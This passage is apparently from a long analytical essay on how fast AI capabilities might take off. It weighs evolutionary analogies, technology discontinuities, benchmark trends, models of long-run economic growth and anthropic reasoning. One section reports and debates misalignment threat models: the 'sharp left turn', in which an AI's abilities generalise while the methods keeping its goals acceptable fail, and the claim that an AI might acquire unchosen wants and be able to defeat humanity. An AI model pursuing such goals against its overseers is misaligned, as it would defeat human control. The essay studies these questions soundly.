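| It is not very useful until a species has good general and social skills | 40% | A real threshold, which developers would also meet |
| It would have been useful, but selection did not favour it directly | 45% | Christiano is right that the jump came from how selection works |
| It is too complex for animals without those other skills to acquire | 15% | Some abilities may come quickly once others are in place |

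To see how a threshold could arise, suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. The skill then passes through about 1/(1 − *p*) learners before someone miscopies it. That is 10 learners when *p* is 90%, 20 when it is 95% and 100 when it is 99%. A species whose copying improves steadily would gain little from culture for a long time and then a great deal. Ngo cited experiments by Lewis and Laland that fit this pattern.

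Christiano's preferred explanation has to account for why natural selection didn't start favoring culture in chimpanzees, despite its benefits. Language is useless without a listener, and listeners need some protection against liars. But Ngo pointed out that animals have evolved many kinds of altruism despite similar obstacles, often starting among relatives. If a little culture would have helped chimpanzees so much, it is odd that it didn't spread the same way.

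Ngo gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. In the comments, he explained that by "simple" he meant changes that about 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture could produce. He gave only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. A reader multiplied the two figures and concluded that, if Christiano's objection requires both claims to be true, it has a 15% chance of succeeding, which leaves Yudkowsky's argument with an 85% chance of surviving it.

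Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, and he was right not to move further. His 30% applies to a very demanding standard. Developers will certainly overlook some simple improvements for a while, but a jump as large as the human one would require them to leave an enormous one unused while everything else advanced.

Another commenter thought Ngo was treating evolution as a clumsy designer when it had not been selecting for culture. The commenter imagined a physicist who studies a lot of mathematics for physics, then learns abstract algebra very quickly when a problem requires it. A graph of the physicist's skill at algebra would show a leap, but that wouldn't mean that people generally learn algebra in leaps or that the physicist had been foolish to neglect it. On this view, developers who reward usefulness will get the gains gradually, even if they are no better at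 searching than evolution was.

That is a good reply, but it assumes that developers can reward the thing they want, which Ngo gave several reasons to doubt. Researchers largely abandoned neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, yet these networks later became the basis of nearly all advanced AI. Developers also don't understand in detail how their networks work, so their intuitions about what is missing may be poor. And they often train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the skills will carry over, as happened with GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained to predict text. If general ability is a by-product of training for something else, AI development looks more like evolution than Christiano supposed.

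The effect of a new idea may also depend on how much computing power is available. A method that doubles what each chip accomplishes gives a laboratory with ten chips the equivalent of ten more, and a laboratory with a million the equivalent of a million more. If good ideas multiply the effect of computing power, then the longer an idea is overlooked while computing power grows, the larger the jump when someone finds it. If computing power can instead substitute for ideas, its steady growth should smooth progress out. Ngo suspected that AI had moved from substitution towards multiplication but was very unsure.

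People can also fill gaps in an AI's abilities. An AI that does nine-tenths of a job is valuable if a person does the rest, whereas an animal that lacks one vital skill dies. This supports Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff, because AI's economic usefulness could rise smoothly even if its underlying abilities improve in jumps.

### What plays the part of evolution

So far both sides have compared evolution with "AI development", which could mean several things. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), separates two levels. When developers train a program to play Pac-Man, the *inner algorithm* is the program itself, which selects moves based on what is on the screen. The *outer algorithm* is the learning procedure that repeatedly edits the program to improve its play. In human evolution, the brain is the inner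 algorithm and natural selection is the outer one.

The comparison is ambiguous because a brain, unlike a simple Pac-Man player, also learns a great deal. The human equivalent of training could be either the millions of years in which selection shaped the brain or the twenty years in which a child learns. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought the child's learning was the better match. On his account, programmers write a learning algorithm, as evolution produced the brain's, and training then corresponds to a person's lifetime of experience. He argued against the alternative, in which an automated search discovers a powerful learning algorithm that its makers didn't write and don't understand. Such a search would have to let each candidate learn for a long time before judging it, which takes a great deal of computation.

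| What corresponds to evolution | What corresponds to a lifetime's learning | When a human-like jump would come |
|---|---|---|
| Training | What a model works out while people are using it | When models begin to build on what they learn in use |
| The research community | Training | When researchers find a much better design or learning method |
| Nothing | Nothing | The human case gives no guidance |

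Language models fit neither of the first two rows neatly. Researchers wrote the training procedure, as Byrnes expected, but models such as GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in a user's request, an ability nobody wrote into them. Training produced this modest form of learning, which makes the top row harder to dismiss than it seemed in 2021. The choice of row also affects how much warning people would get. If the research community plays the part of evolution, people will have to make the crucial change themselves and may see it coming. If training plays that part, the change could happen inside a system while they are watching its average score.

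### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew an alarming conclusion from the comparison with training. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted that some team's AI would eventually begin to generalise far beyond its training and master subjects such as physics and bioengineering. He called this the "sharp left turn". He expected the methods that had kept the AI's goals acceptable to fail at the same moment, because they would not generalise as well as its abilities. His model was again human evolution, in which selection for leaving descendants produced people who are able to fly to the Moon but who also use contraception to avoid having children.

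In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope replied that we know why human abilities took off, and that the reason doesn't apply to AI. He noted that most of what an animal learns dies with it, and only its genes carry information forward. If a brain makes two small updates a second for twenty years, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while selection changes the genes only slightly. If culture preserved just one ten-thousandth of that learning, it would still advance some 100,000 times as fast as the genes. On this account, brains improved smoothly, and human abilities took off when culture began to pass on learning that would otherwise have been lost.

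Pope has the right kind of explanation, but his figure of 100,000 times the speed of genetic change can't describe early humans. At that rate, one generation of culture would equal two million years of evolution. Yet people had been improving on each other's stone tools for perhaps 24,000 generations before anyone farmed. Culture must at first have preserved far less than one ten-thousandth of what people learned, or groups must have kept losing it. Pope's figure also depends on comparing a change in one brain with a change in a population's genes, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other. Both Pope and Soares describe the human transition as more abrupt than the archaeological evidence indicates.

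Pope's case about AI is stronger. Developers put most of their computing into training one large model, which learns from the written record of human culture from the start. Evolution instead ran billions of steps of learning in each lifetime, deleted the result and kept only a slight adjustment to the design. Developers do train each new model more or less from scratch, but if each uses ten times as much computing as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about a ninth as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse would add little. Pope argues that evolution's jump is a poor reason to expect one in AI, because it came from an unusual flaw that AI development doesn't share.

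Models still lose much of what they work out during a task when the task ends, a little like animals without culture, whose learning dies with them. Developers can let a model keep notes, or train its successor on records of its work, and big improvements in either might bring quick gains. These gains would probably be much smaller than those humans got from culture. Companies spend a lot on running their models, but far less than a billion times what they spend on training them, so there is less lost learning to recover.

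Pope thought a fast takeoff could still happen through AIs doing AI research or seeking out new training data for themselves. But he expected neither to release as large a reserve as culture had, and he thought people could study both in existing systems beforehand.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied to Pope later in 2023. He thought Pope had ruled out one mechanism and drawn too broad a conclusion. Culture could be one example of a more general pattern, in which a system becomes capable enough to use a much better way of improving than the process that made it. The two routes that Pope conceded would then be further examples. Developers under competitive pressure may well do things that Pope considered obviously foolish.

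This reply leaves a sharp turn possible but gives up most of the evidence for it. If the mechanism in AI is different, we can't use human history to predict when it will start or how strong it will be. Finding out requires directly studying AI research done by AI, as Pope recommended.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to human evolution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), mainly to argue about what an AI would want. Natural selection "trained" people to pass on their genes, yet people invented birth control and sugar-free sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to be helpful will likewise leave it with strange wants that nobody chose. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that developers can do many things evolution couldn't, such as testing an AI in a wide range of artificial situations and correcting its behaviour in detail. Clara Collier, reviewing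 the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that it offers little argument for the sudden jump in ability that its conclusion depends on. If AIs improve gradually, people can learn from failures in weaker ones.

Max Harms, who works at the same institute as Soares, replied to Collier that the argument doesn't need a jump. However gradually AI improves, there will be a first time that it could defeat humanity if it tried, and people's methods must work then. That is true, but how much relevant practice they will have had by then depends heavily on how different that AI is from its predecessors. So the speed of the change still matters, even if the book's conclusion could hold without a jump.

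### Jumps in technology and in AI

Christiano expected technologies to improve smoothly by default, a claim historians of technology can check. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined nearly forty technological trends for discontinuities. In a 2020 update, it reported ten events that had each clearly advanced some measure by more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. They included the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph, the George Washington Bridge and a superconductor discovered in 1987. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump, but that share overstates how common jumps are because the researchers had looked for trends where somebody suspected one. In a typical trend, such jumps occurred about once in a thousand years.

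Large jumps do occur, though rarely, and several mattered less than their size suggests. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was far larger than earlier ships, but it lost money, and nobody built a bigger one for about forty years. Nuclear weapons amounted to thousands of years of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in the energy released per dollar. Ngo objected that such cases may be poor guides to AI, because few of these technologies depended directly on a resource that was becoming exponentially cheaper, as AI depends on computing.

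AI now has its own record of progress, which Epoch AI's Capabilities Index tracks by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of eight. The speed-up came around the time that developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Researchers had known since 2022 that models do better when they write out intermediate steps, so this training was arguably a simple, powerful change that developers took a couple of years to exploit fully. It produced a mild transition, in which growth became faster but the score did not jump. Growth has been steady since then, with the best score rising from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

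Someone who followed only the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark could conclude that AI had gone through its own version of the human leap in less than six months. The benchmark consists of small game-like environments that a player must explore without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%, according to the revised version of the paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation reported 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in late July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in early September.

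The two records are easier to reconcile than they look. Epoch's index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve,

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*c* − *d*))),

where *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* measures how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The odds of success, meaning the score divided by the shortfall from 100%, then multiply by a fixed amount for every point of capability. Suppose they triple with each point. A model five points below the benchmark's difficulty scores 0.4%, and a model five points above it scores 99.6%. At 15 points a year, AI would cover that distance in eight months without any change in the pace of progress.

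The ARC-AGI-3 scores fit this pattern surprisingly well. Measured in percentage points, progress seems to have sped up sharply, with a gain of 30 points in four months and then 32 in six weeks. Measured in odds, the best score rose from about 1:200 to 3:7 and then to 5:3, roughly tripling each month in both periods, which is fast but steady. There are only three scores, though, and they come from different companies that all had good reason to prepare for a prominent new test. The score also depends on how few moves a system needs, so it isn't a simple success rate. Still, steady progress on a hard test usually takes scores from almost nothing to most of the benchmark, so a rise like this is not in itself evidence of a jump.

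An index of AI capabilities can rise smoothly even when one important ability has jumped, because it averages over many abilities and may give that one little weight. A battery of puzzles for apes and early humans would have had the same weakness. Skill at copying others may have been what led to cities, but it would have been only one item among dozens. A developer looking for a similar jump in AI would need to track particular abilities, such as learning from earlier attempts or improving other AIs, and check each for a break from its trend.

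GPT-6 Astra's results illustrate how much can depend on something outside the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to connect every model to the games. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it plays. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models, but the model was the same in both tests, and the gain came from a better way of handling what it had already seen.

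## Growth speed-ups from foraging to industry

Hanson used whole economies as his precedents and their doubling times as his evidence. He thought the abilities of a single mind were the wrong thing to measure.

In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Robin Hanson divided the human past into three eras of roughly steady growth, which he elsewhere called *growth modes*. Foragers doubled their numbers about every 250,000 years, and farmers about every 900. Under industry, world output has doubled about every 15 years. He estimated that growth sped up about 250-fold when farming began and 60-fold with industry, and that each transition took less time than a single doubling in the previous era. He left out fire, writing and computers because he thought they did not change the growth rate much.

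### Fitting the modes to the data

Hanson (1998) worked out the statistics behind this list in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* and revised them in 2000. He took the economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates of world output, replaced the oldest ones, and ended up with 54 figures covering two million years.

His first model adds together several quantities, each doubling at its own fixed interval. A fast-growing quantity can start out too small to notice, then overtake the others and determine the overall growth rate from then on. A sum of four quantities fit the data with an average error of 1.8%. But one of the four, which doubled every 58 years, didn't correspond to any era he could name. It seemed to be there only because the Industrial Revolution came on more slowly than a plain sum allows.

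So he tried joining each old mode *x* to the new mode *y* with a formula that economists use to describe how well one thing substitutes for another:

*C* = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

If *a* is 1, *C* is the sum of *x* and *y*. The growth rate of *C* is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by *x*^*a* and *y*^*a*, so growth changes to the new rate abruptly when *a* is large and gradually when *a* is near zero. The best fit was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. With those values, farming's weight took about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, which is less than three farming doublings. Industry's weight takes about 430 years, or nearly 70 industrial doublings. Hanson explained the difference by arguing that hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming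 in return.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Speed compared with the mode before | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | About 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 145 times | More than 9.2 so far |

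The doubling time for industry is much shorter than the 15 years people had seen, because in this model the change to industry was only about half complete in 2020. The doubling time is therefore a forecast, and growth so far has been slower than it implies. On Hanson's figures, world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019 and should now be growing at nearly 6% a year. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, by the economist David Roodman (2020), shows that output only doubled over those years. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026, a rate at which output takes about 23 years to double.

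Hanson had run a similar check, fitting both models to the data up to 1900 and forecasting growth in the twentieth century. Output grew 37-fold. The plain sum gave 35-fold, but the model he preferred gave only 22-fold, mainly because it put the change to industry forty years too late. He concluded that his estimates of growth rates were more reliable than his estimates of timing, though growth since 2000 suggests that the rate estimates aren't very reliable either.

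### The next doubling time

To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that the next jump in the growth rate would be about as large as the earlier ones. Dividing a starting doubling time by the size of that jump gives the new doubling time, so the forecast depends on which doubling time one starts from.

| Doubling time under industry | After a 250-fold jump | After a 60-fold jump | After a jump as large as the one from farming to industry |
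|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years (the recent figure Hanson used) | 22 days | 91 days | 91 days (60-fold) |
| 6 years (the pace he thought industry was approaching) | 9 days | 37 days | 15 days (150-fold) |
| 23 years (the pace forecast for 2026) | 34 days | 140 days | 215 days (39-fold) |

Hanson's 2008 forecast of a doubling time of a week to a month fits the six-year row. But it mixes two measurements, because industry is 60 times as fast as farming only if output doubles every 15 years. If the doubling time is heading for six years, the jump was 150-fold, and the forecast should be 9 to 15 days. His 2004 essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, is more consistent. It uses jumps of 150 to 300 times and gives 7 to 16 days.

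Earlier versions of the estimate varied more. In June 1998, Hanson told a mailing list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* to expect a doubling time of between one month and four years. By May 2000 his preferred model gave 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which he called "remarkably precise". That December, Hanson (2000) wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. This last, more cautious wording describes the evidence best. The errors in his starting point show that nobody can know the answer to within a week, but they don't remove the conclusion that some people find absurd, because even the slowest figure in the table has the economy doubling in about seven months.

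The 2004 essay also describes how such a change would unfold if it came on as gradually as industry did. World output would grow 6% in 2040 and 8% in 2042, then 14%, 50%, 150% and finally 500% in 2046, so the change would go from barely noticeable to overwhelming within five years.

Hanson thought the most likely cause of the next speed-up was machines that could replace human workers, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries and no other input is nearly as important. In a later post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he argued that factories can produce their own value in new equipment within weeks or months, but that equipment is little use without workers, who take decades to raise and train. If factories could make the workers too, doubling the machines would double output, and the economy could grow as fast as factories copy themselves.

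This mechanism is real, and it doesn't require machines to become cleverer than people. But Hal Finney (2004), who forwarded the essay to another mailing list, noticed that Hanson had argued elsewhere that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer, and asked how the two views fit together. One possible answer is that computers have mostly helped workers, while the machines Hanson had in mind would replace them. The need for mines, power stations and building permits could still delay the speed-up.

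### Too few cases, and different causes

Brian Holtz, a commenter on LessWrong, objected that the pattern rests on "just two particular transitions in all of human history". Ege Erdil replied that assuming today's growth rate will last forever is no safer, and that any forecast needs some model. Both are right, and basic probability theory shows how much evidence two or three cases provide.

Hanson assumed that the jumps are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If so, after *n* jumps the next one is equally likely to take any of *n* + 1 places in the ranking by size, and *n* − 1 of those places lie between the smallest and largest jumps so far. The chance that it falls within the range already seen is therefore (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which is one in three for the two human jumps and one in two if the jump from brains to hunters also counts. Hanson put his doubt about the pattern at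 a quarter to a half. If that doubt is about whether another such jump will come at all, the chance of a next jump within the observed range falls to between 25% and 38%, even counting all three jumps.

Including brain growth in the series is also questionable. Hanson reached 34 million years by combining the growth of the largest animals' bodies with the growth of brains relative to bodies, though the largest animals have seldom had the largest brains for their size. The series also has no fixed start. In 2004 and 2008 he put the expansion of the universe before brain growth, but in the later post he put genome growth there. A forecaster who can choose the earliest members after seeing the pattern should get less credit for the match.

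Yudkowsky objected, as he did with Moore's law, that a trend may not continue when its causes change. In a comment under *The Weak Inside View*, he told a defender of trend-following, "You're just extending the same graph on outward." Hanson could answer that his series already includes changes of cause, since farming societies grew by different means than foraging ones. In the comments on *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson also protested that he had argued from much more than the statistics of three past jumps.

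Those other arguments help predict whether a jump will come, but not how large it will be. Hanson suggested that a faster mode can't begin until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Farming may have had to wait for enough hunters, and industry for enough farmers. This would explain why the modes came one after another, and perhaps why each lasted for a similar number of doublings. But it doesn't explain why each mode should be about a hundred times as fast as the last, and the forecast depends on a speed-up of that size.

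Hanson in turn used the rarity of jumps to argue against Yudkowsky. An economy has thousands of feedback loops (denser cities produce more inventions, and some inventions allow denser cities), yet only about five have ever changed the overall growth rate much. So the possibility that intelligence might improve intelligence is, by itself, a poor reason to expect the next jump to come from there. The same low odds apply to factories that make their own workers, but for those Hanson has a standard growth model and some idea of how fast factories can copy themselves.

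### One continuous acceleration

Other economists think much the same figures show growth getting faster as the world gets bigger, without distinct modes. In Michael Kremer's classic 1993 model, people live near subsistence, so the population rises to whatever number current technology can feed. Each person has the same small chance of having a useful idea, and everyone can use it. A population twice as large therefore has twice as many ideas, so technology improves twice as fast and the population grows at twice the rate.

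The general equation is

d*y*/d*t* = *s**y*^(1+*B*),

where *y* is population or output, *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly size affects growth. The growth rate, as a share of *y*, is *s**y*^*B*. If *B* is 0, this is ordinary exponential growth. Kremer's model has *B* equal to 1. Mathematically it is the same feedback equation as for a self-improving AI, with *a* equal to 1 + *B*.

Any *B* above zero sends *y* to infinity by a definite date. Each doubling of *y* multiplies the growth rate by 2^*B*, so the next doubling takes only 1/2^*B* as long. With *B* at 1, a doubling that takes 100 years is followed by one of 50 years, then 25, then 12.5, and all the infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. The exact solution is

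*y* = (*s**B*(*t*_c − *t*))^(−1/*B*),

in which *t*_c is the date when the bracket shrinks to zero and *y* becomes infinite. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this curve to two thousand years of population figures in 1960 and announced that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and the rate has since halved.

Kremer's mechanism suggests why. Richer people began to have fewer children, so more output no longer meant more people to have ideas. A commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI* argued that AI able to do human work would restore the link, since more output would again mean more minds. If so, the old curve is relevant to AI even though it fits the last sixty years badly. The commenter also pointed out that Kremer had compared societies cut off from one another and found that those that started with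 more people made faster technological progress. There were only a handful of these societies, though, and they differed in much besides population.

Roodman gave this approach its most careful statistical treatment in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his 2020 essay. He modeled world output since 10,000 BC, including random shocks, such as plagues, that affect everything after them. He estimated *B* at 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. In most of his 10,000 simulated histories, output reached infinity at some point. Actual output stayed mainly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. On his graph, farming and industry look like small fluctuations in one long rise.

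Output has deviated from the curve more than Roodman's model predicts. When Roodman fitted the model only to the years up to 1700 and simulated what came next, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of forecasts from earlier data, while output since 1990 has been low relative to the forecasts. Hanson's modes would produce roughly this pattern, a jump followed by steadier growth. Roodman's curve also overshoots the present by more than Hanson's does. The solution above implies a growth rate of 1/(*B*(*t*_c − *t*)), or about 9% for 2026 with Roodman's median date for the infinity, while the actual rate is near 3%.

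Nobody in this debate expects infinite output. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the equation leaves out something that becomes important when growth is fast. When he added natural resources that production uses up, one simulated economy began to grow explosively and then collapsed. He concluded that the long-run record is stronger evidence of instability, in either direction, than of any particular boom.

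He also had a good reply to people who find steady growth more natural. Growth is steady in the standard model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, because Solow assumed that technology improves at a constant rate regardless of the economy. If the economy can invest its output in new technology as well as new factories, growth is no longer steady. Suppose an economy doubles its workers, capital and skills, and also doubles the efficiency with which it uses them, so that output quadruples. With four times as much to invest, it can add four times as much of everything in the next generation. That triples both its inputs and its efficiency, which raises output ninefold.

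Hanson's series of growth modes, if extended indefinitely, also reaches infinite output in a finite time. If each mode lasts about ten doublings and is a hundred times as fast as the last, the modes take 150 years, 18 months, about five days, and so on, and the whole series takes less than 152 years. Hanson projected only the next mode because he expected physical limits to intervene soon after it.

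### What the ancient figures can support

Choosing between the two readings requires knowing how fast the human population grew thousands of years ago, and the evidence for that is poor. Nearly everyone in this debate uses the population estimates of Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who admitted, half-jokingly, that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

The evidence is weakest for Hanson's foraging era, since he had only two population figures from before 10,000 BC. The first, about 10,000 people two million years ago, is a genetic estimate of how many of our ancestors were breeding, and Roodman noted that many more people may have been alive. The second, half a million people around 750,000 BC, comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, but Roodman multiplied the area in that paper by its population density and got 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed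 that the paper contained a mistake. If the larger number were right, there would have been more people then than at the start of farming, and no steady foraging growth to measure. Older estimates do imply doubling times of about 230,000 and 160,000 years, but Hanson had dismissed them as "forty year old speculations".

Output is even harder to estimate. DeLong estimated ancient incomes from population growth, using a relationship he had observed between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War. Roodman found that income per person rises between AD 1 and 1000 under this method but falls in later estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. In his own series, Roodman assumes that everyone lived on $400 a year until 10,000 BC. When he raised all the old figures together, and then lowered them together, *B* stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. This suggests that a bias shared by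 all the old figures would not change *B* much, but it doesn't test for errors that differ from one century to the next.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) reviewed the sources and found very little support for a long acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. The better archaeological records were, if anything, slightly at odds with the curve. A single change in growth around the Industrial Revolution fitted the evidence at least as well.

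In reply, Christiano accepted that the figures between AD 1 and 1500 were too noisy to use, since overstating or understating the population of AD 1 by a factor of 1.5 could be enough to erase the apparent speed-up. But he thought this only returned everyone to their starting assumptions, and he preferred a curve with few adjustable numbers, whereas Hanson's favourite model has eight. Hanson had reported that his models fitted much better than a simple accelerating curve, with average errors under 2% compared with 10%, but a model with that many adjustable numbers ought to fit better. Christiano also argued that growth since 1500, the only period with decent data, looks like continuous acceleration and nothing like a few steady modes.

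His earlier post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since AD 1: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15, 20 and more than 20. The first eight support his view, but the last two, which come from the best data, don't.

Garfinkel answered that both pictures may be wrong. He thought Hanson's three modes were the neatest alternative, but found it more likely that growth before industry was too messy to summarise and stayed below some rough ceiling. In the same discussion, Roodman granted that growth may speed up in episodes and that these episodes may all be in the past. He objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, when any value above zero leads to an explosion.

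I think Garfinkel has the stronger argument about the ancient world, and it weakens Hanson's case as much as Kremer's. *A note on historical economic growth*, by the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, treats it as undisputed that the industrial era has been far shorter than the eras before it and has had far faster growth. That claim survives Garfinkel's argument. One undoubted speed-up is enough to show that growth rates can change enormously, but not to establish a typical size for such changes or a typical interval between them.

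Recent work also gives a reason to consider slower growth. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that across many countries and periods, productivity (how much an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) rises by similar amounts each year rather than by similar percentages. If that continues, its percentage growth will keep falling. In the equation above, additive growth corresponds to a *B* of −1, far below Kremer's value. But their evidence comes from economies in which people did the research, so it has the same weakness that Yudkowsky saw in Hanson's.

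### Christiano's test of a gradual takeoff

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. This definition avoids most of the disputes above because it uses only figures that statisticians will collect anyway. AI Impacts quotes an accompanying condition, that output should double over eight years before it doubles over two.

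A smooth curve like Roodman's easily passes the gradualists' test. If the first one-year doubling comes at the end of such a curve, the two doublings before it took about 2.1 and 1.5 years, so output had already more than doubled in the preceding four years. Hanson's scenario from 2004 narrowly fails the test, although people usually place him on the gradual side. In his scenario, output first more than doubles in a single year in 2045, after growing by about 97% over the previous four years.

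*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, objects that AI could improve gradually for years and still fail the test, because it might remain a small part of the economy until shortly before it transformed everything. A reply to the post gives an example in which AI can do anything people do, total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which raises the total from two units to four. Over the previous four years, the total had already risen from about one unit to two, because AI output started near zero. Ordinary growth in human output carries that rise past a doubling, so the takeoff barely counts as slow.

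AI output could not grow much faster than threefold a year without the takeoff counting as fast. If it grew tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI was producing only an eighth as much as people. Total output would have grown by perhaps a quarter in the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast. The test therefore depends on how quickly the AI part of the economy grows once it is large enough to matter, which could differ greatly from how quickly AI's abilities improve.

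We can't yet tell which of these cases applies from world growth, which is about 3% in 2026. At that rate output rises by 13% in four years, far short of doubling. But in the tripling example, four years before AI matches people's output, it produces only about 1% as much as they do, which would be hard to tell from an ordinary fluctuation.

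## Whether evolution's success shows that minds are easy to build

Every forecast of takeoff assumes that people can build machines able to do most of what people do. One of the oldest arguments for that assumption is that evolution has already made such minds, and made them blindly. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI researchers to people before the aeroplane, who could see from birds, bats and insects that heavier-than-air flight was possible. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a formal statement in 2010, and Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, spelled out its hidden premises:

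1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for an evolutionary process.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

The case for the third premise is that natural selection is a wasteful way to search for intelligence. It favours whatever leaves more offspring, and a cleverer animal may leave fewer because its brain uses more energy or takes longer to mature. Where life is dangerous, animals die before they benefit from learning. Much of selection acts on the contest between parasites and immune systems, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. An engineer could avoid all this and select for intelligence directly.

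That gives engineers an advantage over evolution, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find a working design. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that someone with enough faith in engineers doesn't need the argument, since sufficiently ingenious people could solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

The second premise looks almost too obvious to defend, and it is the one they spend most of their time on.

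### What every observer would see

Suppose that evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The people on such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them, as would people in a universe where nearly every planet with life produces intelligence. Neither group could infer from this success alone which universe they live in. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

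How much evidence is left depends on how people should reason from their own existence, a question philosophers have not settled. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all observers of your kind. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people and puts them in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand and puts them in rooms 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people, and at first you don't know your room number.

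| Assumption | Before you know your room | After you find it is one of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | Heads and tails equally likely | Heads 100 times as likely |
| Self-sampling with self-indication | Tails 100 times as likely | Heads and tails equally likely |

With self-sampling alone, a low room number is certain under heads and has a 1% chance under tails. Adding self-indication makes tails more likely at first, because tails creates a hundred times as many people, but discovering that your room number is low then makes heads and tails equally likely.

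Self-sampling supports the sceptic's view that evolution's success doesn't show intelligence is easy to evolve. Every civilisation evolved, whether that was easy or hard, so the fact that ours did favours neither hypothesis. This argument requires a very large universe. If the universe is infinite, intelligent life evolves somewhere however long the odds are. But the observable universe has perhaps 10^24 planets, and if those were all that existed, an event with odds of one in 10^1000 per planet would almost certainly have happened nowhere, so our existence would be strong evidence against such odds.

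The self-indication assumption fully restores the second premise. If intelligence is easy to evolve rather than hard, 10^1000 times as many planets have people like us, so someone who began undecided should now think it 10^1000 times as likely to be easy as hard. Even biological evidence favouring the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference. The assumption does not favour intelligence being trivially easy, because then few civilisations would have taken 4.5 billion years to appear, as ours did, and earlier ones might have settled the Earth first.

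It is hard to accept a principle that settles a question about biology without any biological evidence. The principle also implies that anyone who gives even the slightest credence to there being infinitely many observers like us should be certain of it. Some philosophers accept these consequences. Anyone who doesn't needs evidence from details of Earth's history that the selection effect does not influence.

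### Abilities that evolved more than once

The selection effect applies only to what was necessary for people to exist. Anyone who asks whether minds are easy to build must have had ancestors with neurons, however unlikely neurons are, but intelligent octopuses did not also have to evolve on their planet.

Echolocation is a simple example. Suppose it seems equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them. People would exist whether or not it had evolved here, so finding that bats echolocate makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first, even under the self-sampling assumption.

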